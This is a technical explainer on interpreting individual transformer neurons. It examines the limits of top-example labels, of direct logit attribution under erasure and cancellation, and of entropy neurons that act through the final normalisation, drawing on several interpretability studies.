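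To test the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the unembedding and took the highest-scoring token. They compared it with the token that followed the neuron's top example. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1–10. From layer 11 upwards, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

This is strong evidence that keys and values are related in the upper layers, but it doesn't support a general rule that a value predicts what follows its key's pattern. The test is strict, since a value that ranks the correct token second still fails. A more lenient version took the 100 neurons whose values most strongly favoured one token, 97 of them in layers 11–16, and looked at 50 examples for each. For 54 of these neurons, the favoured token followed none of the examples. At the other extreme, one neuron's value favoured "part", which followed 92% of its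 examples, including one that ended in "owing in large".

Single values are even less informative about the layer's combined output. On 4,000 new pieces of text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were typically active. In at least 68% of cases, the highest-scoring token in the layer's output was not the highest-scoring token for any of its 4,096 values. This can happen when several values each give a token a moderately high score. For example, if two values give three tokens the scores $(3,2,0)$ and $(0,2,3)$, their sum is $(3,4,3)$, so the second token scores highest.

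The exceptions, where at least one value's top token matched the layer's, were often easy cases. The token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of them, and the text had fewer than five tokens in 43%. The layer's output also rarely determined the prediction by itself. Adding it to the residual stream usually left the stream's top token unchanged, and when that token did change, the new one was rarely the layer's own top token.

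### The extreme end of one dataset

If at least 10% of a layer's neurons are active at a typical position, an average neuron is active at ten million or more of the 100 million positions in the training text, and its label is based on 25 of them.

A neuron's top examples also depend on the dataset they are drawn from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied an older language model whose final layer produces 768 numbers for each sentence, and treated each number as a neuron. One neuron's top examples among questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Its top examples from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people handling objects such as a document or a business card.

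Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a unit | 25 | 80 |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14 |

Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for this variation. First, each dataset occupies its own region of the model's vector space, so the sentences farthest along a direction differ from one dataset to the next. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the farthest ones often share a topic whether or not the direction represents it. Third, annotators varied in how readily they saw patterns, from about 0.6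 to 1.6 per set.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 1.9% of unit–word pairs, the word became either steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent in all four datasets as the unit's activation increased. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset and almost none in all four.

The study shows that a clear pattern in the top examples from one dataset is weak evidence for a label. It doesn't show that feed-forward neurons are no more meaningful than random directions, because the units it examined, unlike the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer, have no activation function of their own.

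Drawing top examples from more varied text can help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that predict a particular next token. It suggests that the illusion may not affect them, since their top examples came from at least two parts of a mixed text collection, but that it could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines examples from chatbot conversations and web pages, and counts each neuron's distinct concepts.

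Even when drawn from varied text, top examples show only a neuron's extreme activations, and some tests of explanations use only such examples too. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), explanations based on top examples predicted the activations of text neurons better than explanations based on random examples (scores of 0.240 and 0.149). But the test examples also came from each neuron's top 20, so the comparison shows only that top examples help predict activations on other top examples.

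A neuron may serve different concepts at different activation levels. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) tests this by masking only the range of activations associated with one concept. In one experiment with four classes, masking lowered accuracy by 79 to 96 percentage points on the target class and by 13 to 28 points on the other classes, so the ranges were partly specific to a class but still overlapped. Labelling errors can also affect circuits built from neurons, because work such as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) attaches a short description to each neuron.

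### Scoring the whole activation range

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) argued that many neurons with several unrelated meanings appear to have just one if researchers look only at their top examples. The paper studied a small transformer with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

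"Towards Monosemanticity" trains sparse autoencoders on the activations of a 512-neuron feed-forward layer to find features that can be studied as an alternative to neurons. Each feature is a weighted combination of the neurons, and the version studied most closely has 4,096 features.

"Towards Monosemanticity" compared features with neurons by dividing each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampling text from each. One of the researchers scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant the unit was quite interpretable. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis about it. In another test, a language model used each unit's label to judge which tokens the unit would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features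 and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Top examples can miss a feature that is spread over many neurons, such as one for Arabic script. This feature had weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 of the layer's 512 neurons, but only one neuron had any Arabic text among its top 20 examples, and it had just one such example. Someone who labelled every neuron from its top examples would probably conclude that the layer doesn't represent Arabic script.

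The features had limits too. Their labels described strong activations better than weak ones. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation lost 21% of the layer's contribution to prediction, so even perfect labels for all the features would leave part of the layer unexplained.

Bricken and colleagues found another way for neurons to mix meanings without superposition. Suppose a model has one on–off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with a different correct token. If the neuron is active in only one context, the model can predict that context's token perfectly but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If the neuron is active in two contexts, the model splits its probability between two tokens in every context, and the average loss falls to $\ln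 2\approx0.69$, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

### Neurons compared with learned features

Ye and colleagues found a much smaller gap between neurons and features in larger models. They applied SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, to the neurons themselves. The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, followed by one of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Units | Label score | Probing accuracy | Separation score | Variance recovered (%) |
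|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.17 / 0.22 | 70 / 59 |
| All neurons | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 100 / 100 |
| Neurons, ten largest activations only | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 16 / 24 |
| Neurons of a randomly initialised model | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.00 / 0.05 | 100 / 100 |

To compute the label score, a language model summarises the texts that activate a unit and then predicts whether the unit is active on new texts. Probing measures how well activations reveal a property such as sentiment. The separation score measures how well different units isolate two properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession.

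The last row matters most for the claim that neurons are "nearly as interpretable". In Gemma, neurons beat the untrained baseline's label score by only 0.03, while features beat it by 0.10. In Llama, the margins are 0.10 and 0.16. Much of the similarity in raw scores comes from the high baseline. The reported uncertainty on each label score is also about ±0.25, which is larger than the gap between neurons and features.

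Keeping only the ten largest activations at each position raises the neurons' label score almost to that of the features. Neurons seem easier to label when they are among the most strongly active in the layer, but those ten neurons recover only 16% or 24% of the variance in the layer's output.

Neurons did better than features on one measure, which penalises splitting a simple concept across several units. In Gemma, neurons scored 0.000 and features 0.087 (lower is better). But the untrained model scored 0.007, so a low score is not evidence that neurons are meaningful.

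In a separate test, one of the researchers judged 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma by their top ten texts, without knowing which were which, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. Geva and colleagues found a pattern for every neuron, but they studied a different model and used a different standard. They counted a pattern if it appeared in at least three of 25 examples, while the researcher in the later study judged whether the unit as a whole had a clear meaning.

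These results don't directly contradict those of Bricken and colleagues, who scored the strength of activations across the whole range. The label score measures only whether a unit is active, and the human test used only top texts. Ye and colleagues also counted only positive values as activations, although gated neurons can have strong negative ones.

The two approaches can also find different features even when their scores are similar. Ye and colleagues compared Gemma's neurons with the features of a transcoder, a sparse model that predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Of the 9,216 neurons, 5.7% had a value that closely matched a transcoder feature, with a cosine above 0.9. For 41%, no feature reached a cosine of 0.3. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated meanings that neurons mix or introduced features that the layer doesn't use.

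### Splitting a neuron's weights

If a neuron has several meanings, a researcher can try to separate them instead of looking for a single label. Avrahamy and colleagues do this with ROTATE, which finds several directions, which they call vocabulary channels, in the neuron's weight vector $w$ without running the model on text.

ROTATE starts from the scores that a vector gives to all tokens when multiplied by the unembedding $U$. If a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are near the average, the scores have high kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Avrahamy and colleagues take high kurtosis as a sign of a single, coherent concept. ROTATE changes the direction of $w$ to obtain a vector $v$ that minimises

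$$-\lambda\log\!\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\big)+1-\cos(v,w).$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, the second keeps $v$ close to $w$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. ROTATE then masks the tokens that stand out and repeats the search, 50 times for each vector. Without masking, the search keeps finding almost the same direction.

One neuron in Gemma 2 2B activated positively on technical text about negation or polarity, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its channels help explain both responses. Channels of its gate vector matched "negative" and "until", and channels of its linear input vector helped determine the sign.

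Avrahamy and colleagues tested channels of the gate vector on 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma and Llama. To test faithfulness, they had a language model write texts that matched a channel's description and texts that didn't. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. To test completeness, they gave a language model a text that strongly activated the neuron and had it choose among five descriptions, four of which belonged to other neurons.

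| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.46–0.71 | 0.49–0.60 |
| Autoencoder features closest to the neuron's weights | 0.33–0.49 | 0.36–0.49 |
| Random baseline | 0.17–0.25 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did better in every layer tested, but more than half of Gemma's channels failed the faithfulness test. The researchers had chosen these layers because they align well with the vocabulary. In the other layers they tried, completeness was between 0.36 and 0.44. The texts used to test completeness came from the 1,000 strongest activations among two million tokens, so they still covered only the top 0.05%.

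Removing a channel from the gate vector drove the neuron's activation towards zero on texts assigned to that channel and barely changed it on others. This result follows partly from the set-up. Each text was assigned to the channel with the largest dot product with the input, so removing that channel would tend to remove much of the response.

A channel's tokens are also less directly linked to the original weights than the name suggests. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, the channels' top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the neuron's own scores, about what random selection would give. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds more than the neuron's obvious tokens. It also means that the neuron's own token scores provide little support for the labels, so the behavioural tests are essential.

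The final comparison tested ROTATE's descriptions of 150 Llama neurons against descriptions based on top examples. Given a text that activated a neuron, a language model chose the description that explained it better. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, ROTATE's descriptions beat an optimised set based on top examples in 63–69% of comparisons. On the top 100 texts, they nearly tied with descriptions that combined top examples with the neuron's own token scores. Top examples therefore seem adequate for describing a neuron's strongest activations but less so for those just below them.

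However, this test favours broad descriptions. A ROTATE description combines channels from both input vectors, and the judge saw only texts that activated the neuron, so a description that also fitted texts that don't activate it would not score lower. ROTATE can also miss functions that don't correspond to particular tokens, such as tracking position or adjusting the model's confidence.

### Groups of neurons

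A concept may also depend on several neurons together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, looked for groups of neurons that are active together. They put activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximated it as

$$A\approx ZY .$$

Each column of $Z$ describes a group by giving each neuron a weight, and the method keeps only the largest weights. $Y$ gives the strength of each group for each token. Its entries can't be negative, so groups can be added together but not subtracted. The weights in $Z$ can be positive or negative, which allows for neurons with negative activations.

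A language model labelled each group from the texts that used it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five that didn't. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, more than 75% of the groups matched the activations better on the fitting sentences than on the others. If the labels were meaningless, about half would do so by chance. The results were comparable to those of public autoencoders, and the groups steered the model's text towards a concept better.

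Related concepts often shared neurons. The groups for different weekdays had a common core, plus neurons specific to each day. A core neuron's top examples might all mention Tuesday, but the label "Tuesday" would be too narrow, because the neuron distinguishes Tuesday from Friday only in combination with other neurons.

### Every neuron in one layer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tried to characterise all 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small (layer 11, counting from zero). Using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, Balogh assigned roles to 27 neurons, less than 1% of the layer. The other 3,040 or so stayed entangled and were not given individual roles, although Balogh notes that sparse autoencoders might separate some of their functions.

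Seven of the 27 are "consensus" neurons, each active on 79–91% of tokens, so their labels, such as "clausal continuation", describe tendencies within very broad activity rather than rare patterns. The layer tends to raise the probability of the correct next token when few of these neurons are active, and lowers it slightly on average when at least five are.

The other 20 include an indicator neuron that is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, often word fragments. Balogh sorted these 20 by how often they were active on the same tokens as the indicator.

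| Group | Neurons | Described role | Share of output length on those tokens (%) | Change in perplexity when set to zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Push towards common words such as "the" | 54 | +0.2 |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates | 23 | +1.3 |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4 | −0.3 |

The core neurons contribute the most to the output vector but matter much less for prediction than the differentiators. Removing the indicator neuron alone changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. Its activation is a reliable sign that the other neurons are in a particular state, but it does not cause that state. We can therefore accurately describe when a neuron is active and still know little about what it does.

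Balogh also tested labels that describe a neuron as storing a fact. For each of 20 factual prompts, a gradient-based method selected the 20 neurons with the most influence on the answer. Eight neurons were selected for at least 16 of the prompts, which would be surprising if each stored a particular fact. Setting the selected neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, so in this layer, at least, they mostly lowered the probability of the facts they seemed to store.

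## Tracing outputs: how later layers change what a neuron wrote

Researchers often measure a neuron's contribution to a prediction by direct attribution, as in the three-neuron example at the start, where the neurons were in the last layer. The same arithmetic applies to a neuron in an earlier layer, but later layers can use, remove or outweigh what the neuron wrote.

### What direct attribution holds fixed

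At each position, the final stream $s$ is the sum of every neuron's contribution $a_iv_i$ and a remainder $r$, which contains the embedding, the attention outputs and any biases. Write $\sigma$ for the scale of the final normalisation and $u_t$ for token $t$'s unembedding vector, with any gains folded in as for the keys earlier. (For LayerNorm, the mean subtraction folds in too.) The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

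$$\mathrm{logit}_t=\frac{s\cdot u_t}{\sigma}=\frac{r\cdot u_t}{\sigma}+\sum_i\frac{a_i\,(v_i\cdot u_t)}{\sigma}.$$

Neuron $i$'s share is its term in the last sum. For neuron 1 in the earlier example, this gave $2\times4/10=0.8$.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, derive the same split for whole layers. They show that a layer's share equals its direct effect, which is how much the logit drops when the layer's output is set to zero and everything else keeps its original value. They first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, which would give neuron 2 in the example a share of zero.

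"Everything else" covers a lot:

- the final scale $\sigma$, although a different contribution would change the length of the stream
- the outputs of all later layers, although the neuron's contribution is part of their input
- the attention patterns, which determine what moves between positions

A neuron can also affect predictions at later positions, but only through attention, so direct attribution gives it no share of those predictions.

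Some architectures require further assumptions. OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream, so *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) holds the scale of that normalisation fixed as well. The model studied in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) has four residual streams, so a neuron's share would also depend on how the model routes outputs among them.

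### Directions that later layers read

Suppose the stream has three coordinates and starts at zero. Token A's logit is the first coordinate, B's is the second, and the third affects neither. An early neuron adds $(-0.2,\,0,\,1)$. A later neuron has the key $(0,0,1)$ and the value $(2,0,0)$, so it has an activation of 1 and adds $(2,0,0)$. Without normalisation, A's logit is 1.8. Direct attribution assigns −0.2 of this to the early neuron and 2 to the later one. The early neuron appears to suppress A, but without it the later neuron would be inactive and A's logit would fall to 0.

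Such misreadings are most likely in early layers, because more layers follow. Some evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, this in effect assumes that later layers add nothing. In GPT-2, the results approach the final prediction fairly steadily with each layer. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, however, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for a sample text before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token rather than a plausible next one.

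The lens is also biased towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared them with the model's average predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Their alternative, the tuned lens, first passes the stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ through a learned map $A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell$, trained to match the model's final prediction. This greatly reduced the bias and predicted text better than the logit lens. The intermediate stream therefore contains information about the prediction, but often in directions that the unembedding doesn't decode correctly.

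The tuned lens can't simply fix direct attribution, though. If we passed each neuron's value through $A_\ell$, the shares would add up to the lens's approximation of the logit, not the model's actual logit. The map may also reflect what later layers usually compute from the stream, which would credit early neurons with some of that computation.

Layer-by-layer measurements also suggest that vocabulary readings work best late in the model. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models similar to GPT-2 and converted each layer's output into token scores. The scores from feed-forward layers were about 85 degrees from the final logits through most of the network, and about 55 degrees in the last layer. When Oskin applied the logit lens to the residual stream, the token that the model finally predicted ranked first and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average, and in 39% of cases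 only from the last layer.

An early output at a right angle to the final logits can still raise and lower many tokens' scores, just not in the pattern of the final prediction. The angle therefore doesn't justify Oskin's description of the early outputs as lying in directions that the unembedding discards. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) states more carefully that the unembedding reads the whole stream, but some directions move the logits very little. Early neurons can therefore have token scores that look meaningful but reveal little about what the neurons do.

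In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin tested what later components read from earlier ones. When Oskin used the unembedding to translate an earlier component's output into tokens, the result had no correlation (−0.02) with the tokens that the later component responded to. Oskin then represented each token by the average input to the later component's layer when that token is present, and scored both components this way. The correlation rose to 0.28, which is still modest but shows that two components can be connected even when the unembedding doesn't reveal it.

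In another experiment, Oskin measured how much later layers add to an early contribution by inserting a small vector into the stream at 10% of positions and recording the resulting change in the final stream. For vectors inserted before layer 2 (counting from zero), the change had a cosine of only 0.11 with the inserted vector. For those inserted before the last layer, the cosine was between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the type of direction.

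The inserted vector is still a term in the final sum, so the rest of the change is the later layers' response. If that response were at a right angle to the vector, a cosine of 0.11 between the vector and the total change would mean that the response was about nine times as long as the vector. Direct attribution would credit the early vector only with its own term and would assign the response to later components. A low cosine could also mean that later layers had cancelled part of the vector.

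### Contributions that later components remove

A transformer has many more neurons than residual stream dimensions, so Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* speculated that some components free up space by clearing what earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) found a case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The erased output came from an attention head, one of several units that make up an attention layer, but direct attribution works the same way for heads and neurons.

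To track the output $w$ of a component through later versions of the stream $h$, they used the projection ratio

$$\frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2},$$

which is 1 if the stream contains the whole output and 0 if it contains none of it. Across 300 samples of training text, the ratio for one head in the first layer rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. It then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third layer. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the first head's output.

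The opposite outputs could have been a coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from what the six heads copied into the stream and left everything else unchanged. The projection ratio then stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to the first head's output when they removed it.

This makes direct attribution misleading, because an analyst who looked only at the first head would see a large effect that mostly disappears before the output. The first head's share of the gap between the top two tokens correlated at −0.70 with the erasing heads' shares. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

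Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts on which the head's share would look convincing. They chose tokens whose unembedding vectors aligned with the head's output and wrote sentences that made those tokens natural continuations. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and by direct attribution, the head favours "bottom" over "top". But replacing the head's input with unrelated text left this share almost unchanged, while the same replacement strongly affected the other heads with large shares.

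The test shows that the head's share doesn't depend on the prompt, but the head could still have an effect, because a constant output could favour "bottom" much as a bias would. The projection ratios are better evidence that little of the output remains.

The study covers one head in a small model, and Janiak and colleagues call for tests on other components and model sizes. McGrath and colleagues had already found related behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 factual prompts. Late feed-forward layers often lowered the logit of the model's top token, and did so less when the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted it. This is consistent with erasure, but they measured a single logit, not a direction in the residual stream. The late layers might instead be making the model less confident in its top token, whichever component promoted it.

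*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar behaviour in single neurons. The researchers ablated an attention head in Pythia 160M and, for each token, picked the neuron that compensated most in the last feed-forward layer. In the intact model, that neuron's direct effect was typically negative, even though the layer's total direct effect was almost always positive. Because they picked the most extreme neuron each time, the result doesn't show how many neurons behave this way.

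### Large contributions that cancel

Opposite contributions can also cancel even when neither component responds to the other. Suppose the last layer receives the stream $(10,2)$ and contains two neurons. Token A's logit is again the first coordinate of the normalised stream.

| Source | Activation | Value | Contribution | Share of A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming stream | – | – | (10, 2) | 1.0 |
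| Neuron P | 5 | (20, 0) | (100, 0) | 10.0 |
| Neuron Q | 4 | (−24, 0) | (−96, 0) | −9.6 |

The final stream is $(14,2)$, with a scale of 10, so A's logit is 1.4. The two neurons together contribute 0.4 of this, but each one's share is at least 24 times that size. Removing both barely changes A's logit, which becomes 1.39. P still matters a great deal when Q is present, since removing only P lowers the logit to −1.41.

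The shares can even be arbitrary. If two neurons always have the same activation, we can add any vector to one neuron's value and subtract it from the other's without changing the layer's output for any input. This lets us make the two neurons' shares as large as we like. Trained neurons are rarely exact duplicates, but a similar shift is possible between neurons that are often active together.

Oskin measured cancellation in 18 models. For each confident prediction, Oskin added up the negative shares of all feed-forward neurons and attention channels (single coordinates of a head's output) and compared the size of that total with the net contribution. The negative total was typically seven times the net, and 20 times in the 12-layer model Oskin studied most closely.

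With so much cancellation, there is no single answer to the question of how many components produce a prediction. Oskin ranked the 46,080 components of the 12-layer model by share and counted how many it took to reach 90% of a total:

| Total used | Components needed (median) |
|---|---|
| Net contribution | 53 |
| Sum of positive shares | 11,974 |
| Sum of absolute shares | 23,971 |

In twelve models of up to seven billion parameters from other developers, the first count ranged from 31 to 330 and the last from about 3,300 to 210,000.

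Oskin argues that the net count is the right one and that the cancelling contributions are mostly routine processing. As evidence, Oskin predicted each layer's update from its input with a fixed linear map, which accounted for 74% of the update's length (about 55% of its squared length). But the small count partly follows from its definition. If the negative shares add up to 20 times the net, the positive ones add up to 21 times the net, so the top 53 components need to supply only about 4% of the positive total. The other positive shares still matter, because without them the total would be negative.

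A whole layer's total can also hide cancellation within the layer. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin found that attention layers contributed almost nothing to the answer's logit. Yet in a model with the same design, 27% of the components in the net count were attention channels. Cancellation between channels could explain both results.

An extreme case of cancellation came from models that Oskin trained to make every layer's output resemble the final prediction when read through the unembedding. The feed-forward layers added an average of 9,103 to the answer's logit and the attention layers subtracted 8,113, whereas the feed-forward total in ordinary models was +255. The usable models predicted text almost as well as ordinary ones, so neither this training nor good performance rules out cancellation.

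### Features that do not trace to one neuron

Even without erasure or cancellation, crediting a feature to a single neuron fails if many neurons write it together. Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* examined this using the signs of individual residual stream coordinates. In this study, a feature is a set of coordinates whose signs match across similar tokens. To find one, Nalagatla picked a random token, found the 20 tokens with the most similar signs, and kept the coordinates on which all 20 agreed. This gave 1,500 features per model, with about 900 coordinates each in Qwen 3.5 4B.

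Nalagatla then compared each feature with the values of the neurons in the feed-forward layer just before it, and counted a neuron as a match if more than 70% of the signs agreed. Random signs would agree about 50% of the time.

| Model | Features with a matching neuron, small weights ignored (%) | All weights counted (%) | Median agreement of 200 neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 20.1 | 6 | 79 |
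| Gemma 3 4B | 19.7 | 2 | 85 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 0.2 | 76 |

Under the stricter count, random weights never produced a match, so training does create some neurons that write much of a feature's pattern. But even under the more lenient count, about 80% or more of the features have no such neuron.

For the last column, Nalagatla selected, for each feature, the 200 neurons that agreed with it best and took a majority vote of their signs. With this vote, 99.9% of features in Qwen 3.5 4B passed the 70% mark. Nalagatla concludes that groups of neurons write the features together.

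Selecting neurons this way makes the conclusion unreliable, because random weights would pass the same test. If 9,216 neurons, the number in Qwen, had 900 random signs each, the 200 that best matched a given pattern would agree with it on about 54% of coordinates. A majority vote would average out their independent errors and match about 87% of the pattern, more than the trained neurons achieved. So the figure of 200 isn't an estimate of how many neurons a feature needs. The study also didn't test whether the selected neurons are active together. When Nalagatla instead chose neurons in two vision models by their activity on a category, their majority vote matched only 50% and 52% of the signs.

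The same study provides more evidence that later layers change what earlier ones wrote. The coordinates that represented a category in one layer overlapped with those in another no more than expected by chance. In the 64-layer Qwen3 32B, reversing a feature's signs at layer 48 had no effect on the output, but reversing them at layer 60 lowered the logits of related tokens by 5 to 9, although the features were about equally easy to detect at both layers. Nalagatla suggests that the layers after 48 rebuild the pattern from earlier context.

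### Where direct attribution works

Despite these problems, the shares always add up to the logit, and McGrath and colleagues point out that every change in the logits must eventually come through some component's direct effect. Direct attribution therefore correctly identifies which components wrote the final logits. The mistake is to treat a neuron's share as its whole role, or as the amount the logit would change if the neuron were removed.

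The gap between the two is smallest in late layers. After the last feed-forward layer, only the final normalisation comes between a neuron and the logits, so no later layer can change or erase the neuron's output. In Oskin's 12-layer models, this last feed-forward layer supplied about a third of the answer's logit. In Chinchilla 7B, direct effects correlated well with the effects of ablation only in late layers.

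Shares also predict the effect of strengthening a component. Oskin multiplied the activations of single components by 2, 4 or 8 and checked whether the tokens favoured by each component's share moved more than tokens favoured by other components. They did in 94–97% of cases in three public models. The sign of the activation must be included, because in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which have gated neurons, nearly half of the components behind a prediction had negative activations. When Oskin ignored the sign, the predicted direction was right for only 4% and 11% of those components, respectively.

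In the 12-layer model, the test worked even for components in the first layer. This is consistent with the evidence on early layers, because the test shows only whether a component's direct effect is detectable among its other effects. An early neuron could pass even if most of its effect on the output comes through later layers.

Even accurate shares for late neurons don't make comparisons between layers fair. In the 12-layer model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 components with the largest shares changed the prediction almost as often for the earlier half (29% of cases) as for the later half (32%). Oskin did not always find this imbalance in other models. Where it occurs, a likely reason is that early components act through later ones, which then receive the credit.

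## Normalisation tests: neurons that act through the scale of the residual stream

Even in the last layer, a neuron can affect a prediction considerably through the final normalisation while its direct share is close to zero.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the normalisation scales every vector to length 1. Token A's score is the first coordinate of the normalised vector, and token B's score is the negative of A's. A stream of $(3,0)$ normalises to $(1,0)$, so the scores are 1 and −1. If a neuron adds $(0,4)$, the stream becomes $(3,4)$, which has length 5 and normalises to $(0.6,\,0.8)$. A's score falls from 1 to 0.6, B's rises from −1 to −0.6, and A's probability drops from 0.88 to 0.77. Direct attribution assigns the neuron zero for both scores, because the neuron adds zero to the first coordinate.

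The neuron has shrunk both scores by the same factor, which keeps their order but makes the model less confident. This is much like raising the sampling temperature, which divides all the logits by a constant. But if the stream is already $(3,4)$, a neuron that adds $(0,-4)$ shortens it and raises A's score from 0.6 to 1, so a neuron's effect on the scale depends on what else is in the stream.

### Long values with almost no direct effect

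Weight decay penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. Following this reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that had the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet affected the logits more evenly than any other neuron. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalisation scale rose sharply and the model's predictions became less certain, but the correct token's rank hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability.

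A neuron in the previous layer had a value pointing almost the opposite way (a cosine of −0.89), and raising its activation made predictions more certain. In some cases, raising the first neuron's activation also made predictions more certain. Gurnee and colleagues did not explain this, but it could happen whenever the rest of the residual stream points against the first neuron's value.

Forcing an activation to unusual values shows what a neuron can do, not what it does on ordinary text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the second question. They looked in the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with long values $v$ and a low value of

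$$\mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{u_t\cdot v}{\|u_t\|\,\|v\|}\right),$$

the variance, across all tokens $t$, of the cosine between the neuron's value and the token's unembedding vector $u_t$. A low variance means that the neuron pushes all tokens about equally, which barely changes the softmax output.

They compared six entropy neurons with 100 random ones. To measure each neuron's total effect, they replaced its activation with its average and recorded the absolute change in the model's loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the test with the denominator of the final LayerNorm held at its original value, which gives what they call the direct effect. The direct effect was much smaller than the total effect for the entropy neurons, but about the same for the random ones.

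One minus the ratio of a neuron's direct effect to its total effect estimates the share of its effect that depends on the scale. For entropy neurons, the estimate was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. These shares are approximate because a neuron's direct effect and its effect through the scale can partly cancel.

Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition of the unembedding to find where entropy neurons write in the residual stream. The decomposition ranks directions in the stream by how strongly the unembedding scales them. In GPT-2 Small, this strength fell to almost zero for roughly the last dozen of the 768 directions, and the entropy neurons' values lay almost entirely within these. Dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes some activations, may encourage such near-zero directions. Of two Pythia 160M models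 that differed only in the use of dropout, the one trained with it had a weaker unembedding overall, especially in the weakest directions.

### What activates an entropy neuron

A neuron can have a specific trigger even if its value favours no particular token. Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of one of GPT-2 Small's strongest entropy neurons at its average. The loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose where it had been confidently wrong. In one text, the model strongly expected "otherapy" after "Mes", but the text continued differently, and the neuron's activity limited the resulting loss.

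The neuron was especially active on repeated text. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, the model can predict the second copy with great confidence. Capping the neuron during the second copy reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, compared with up to 20% for phrases that recurred in ordinary text. Disabling an attention head that detects repetition substantially lowered the neuron's activation. So people can describe what activates this neuron, but they would learn nothing about its role from a list of the tokens its value promotes.

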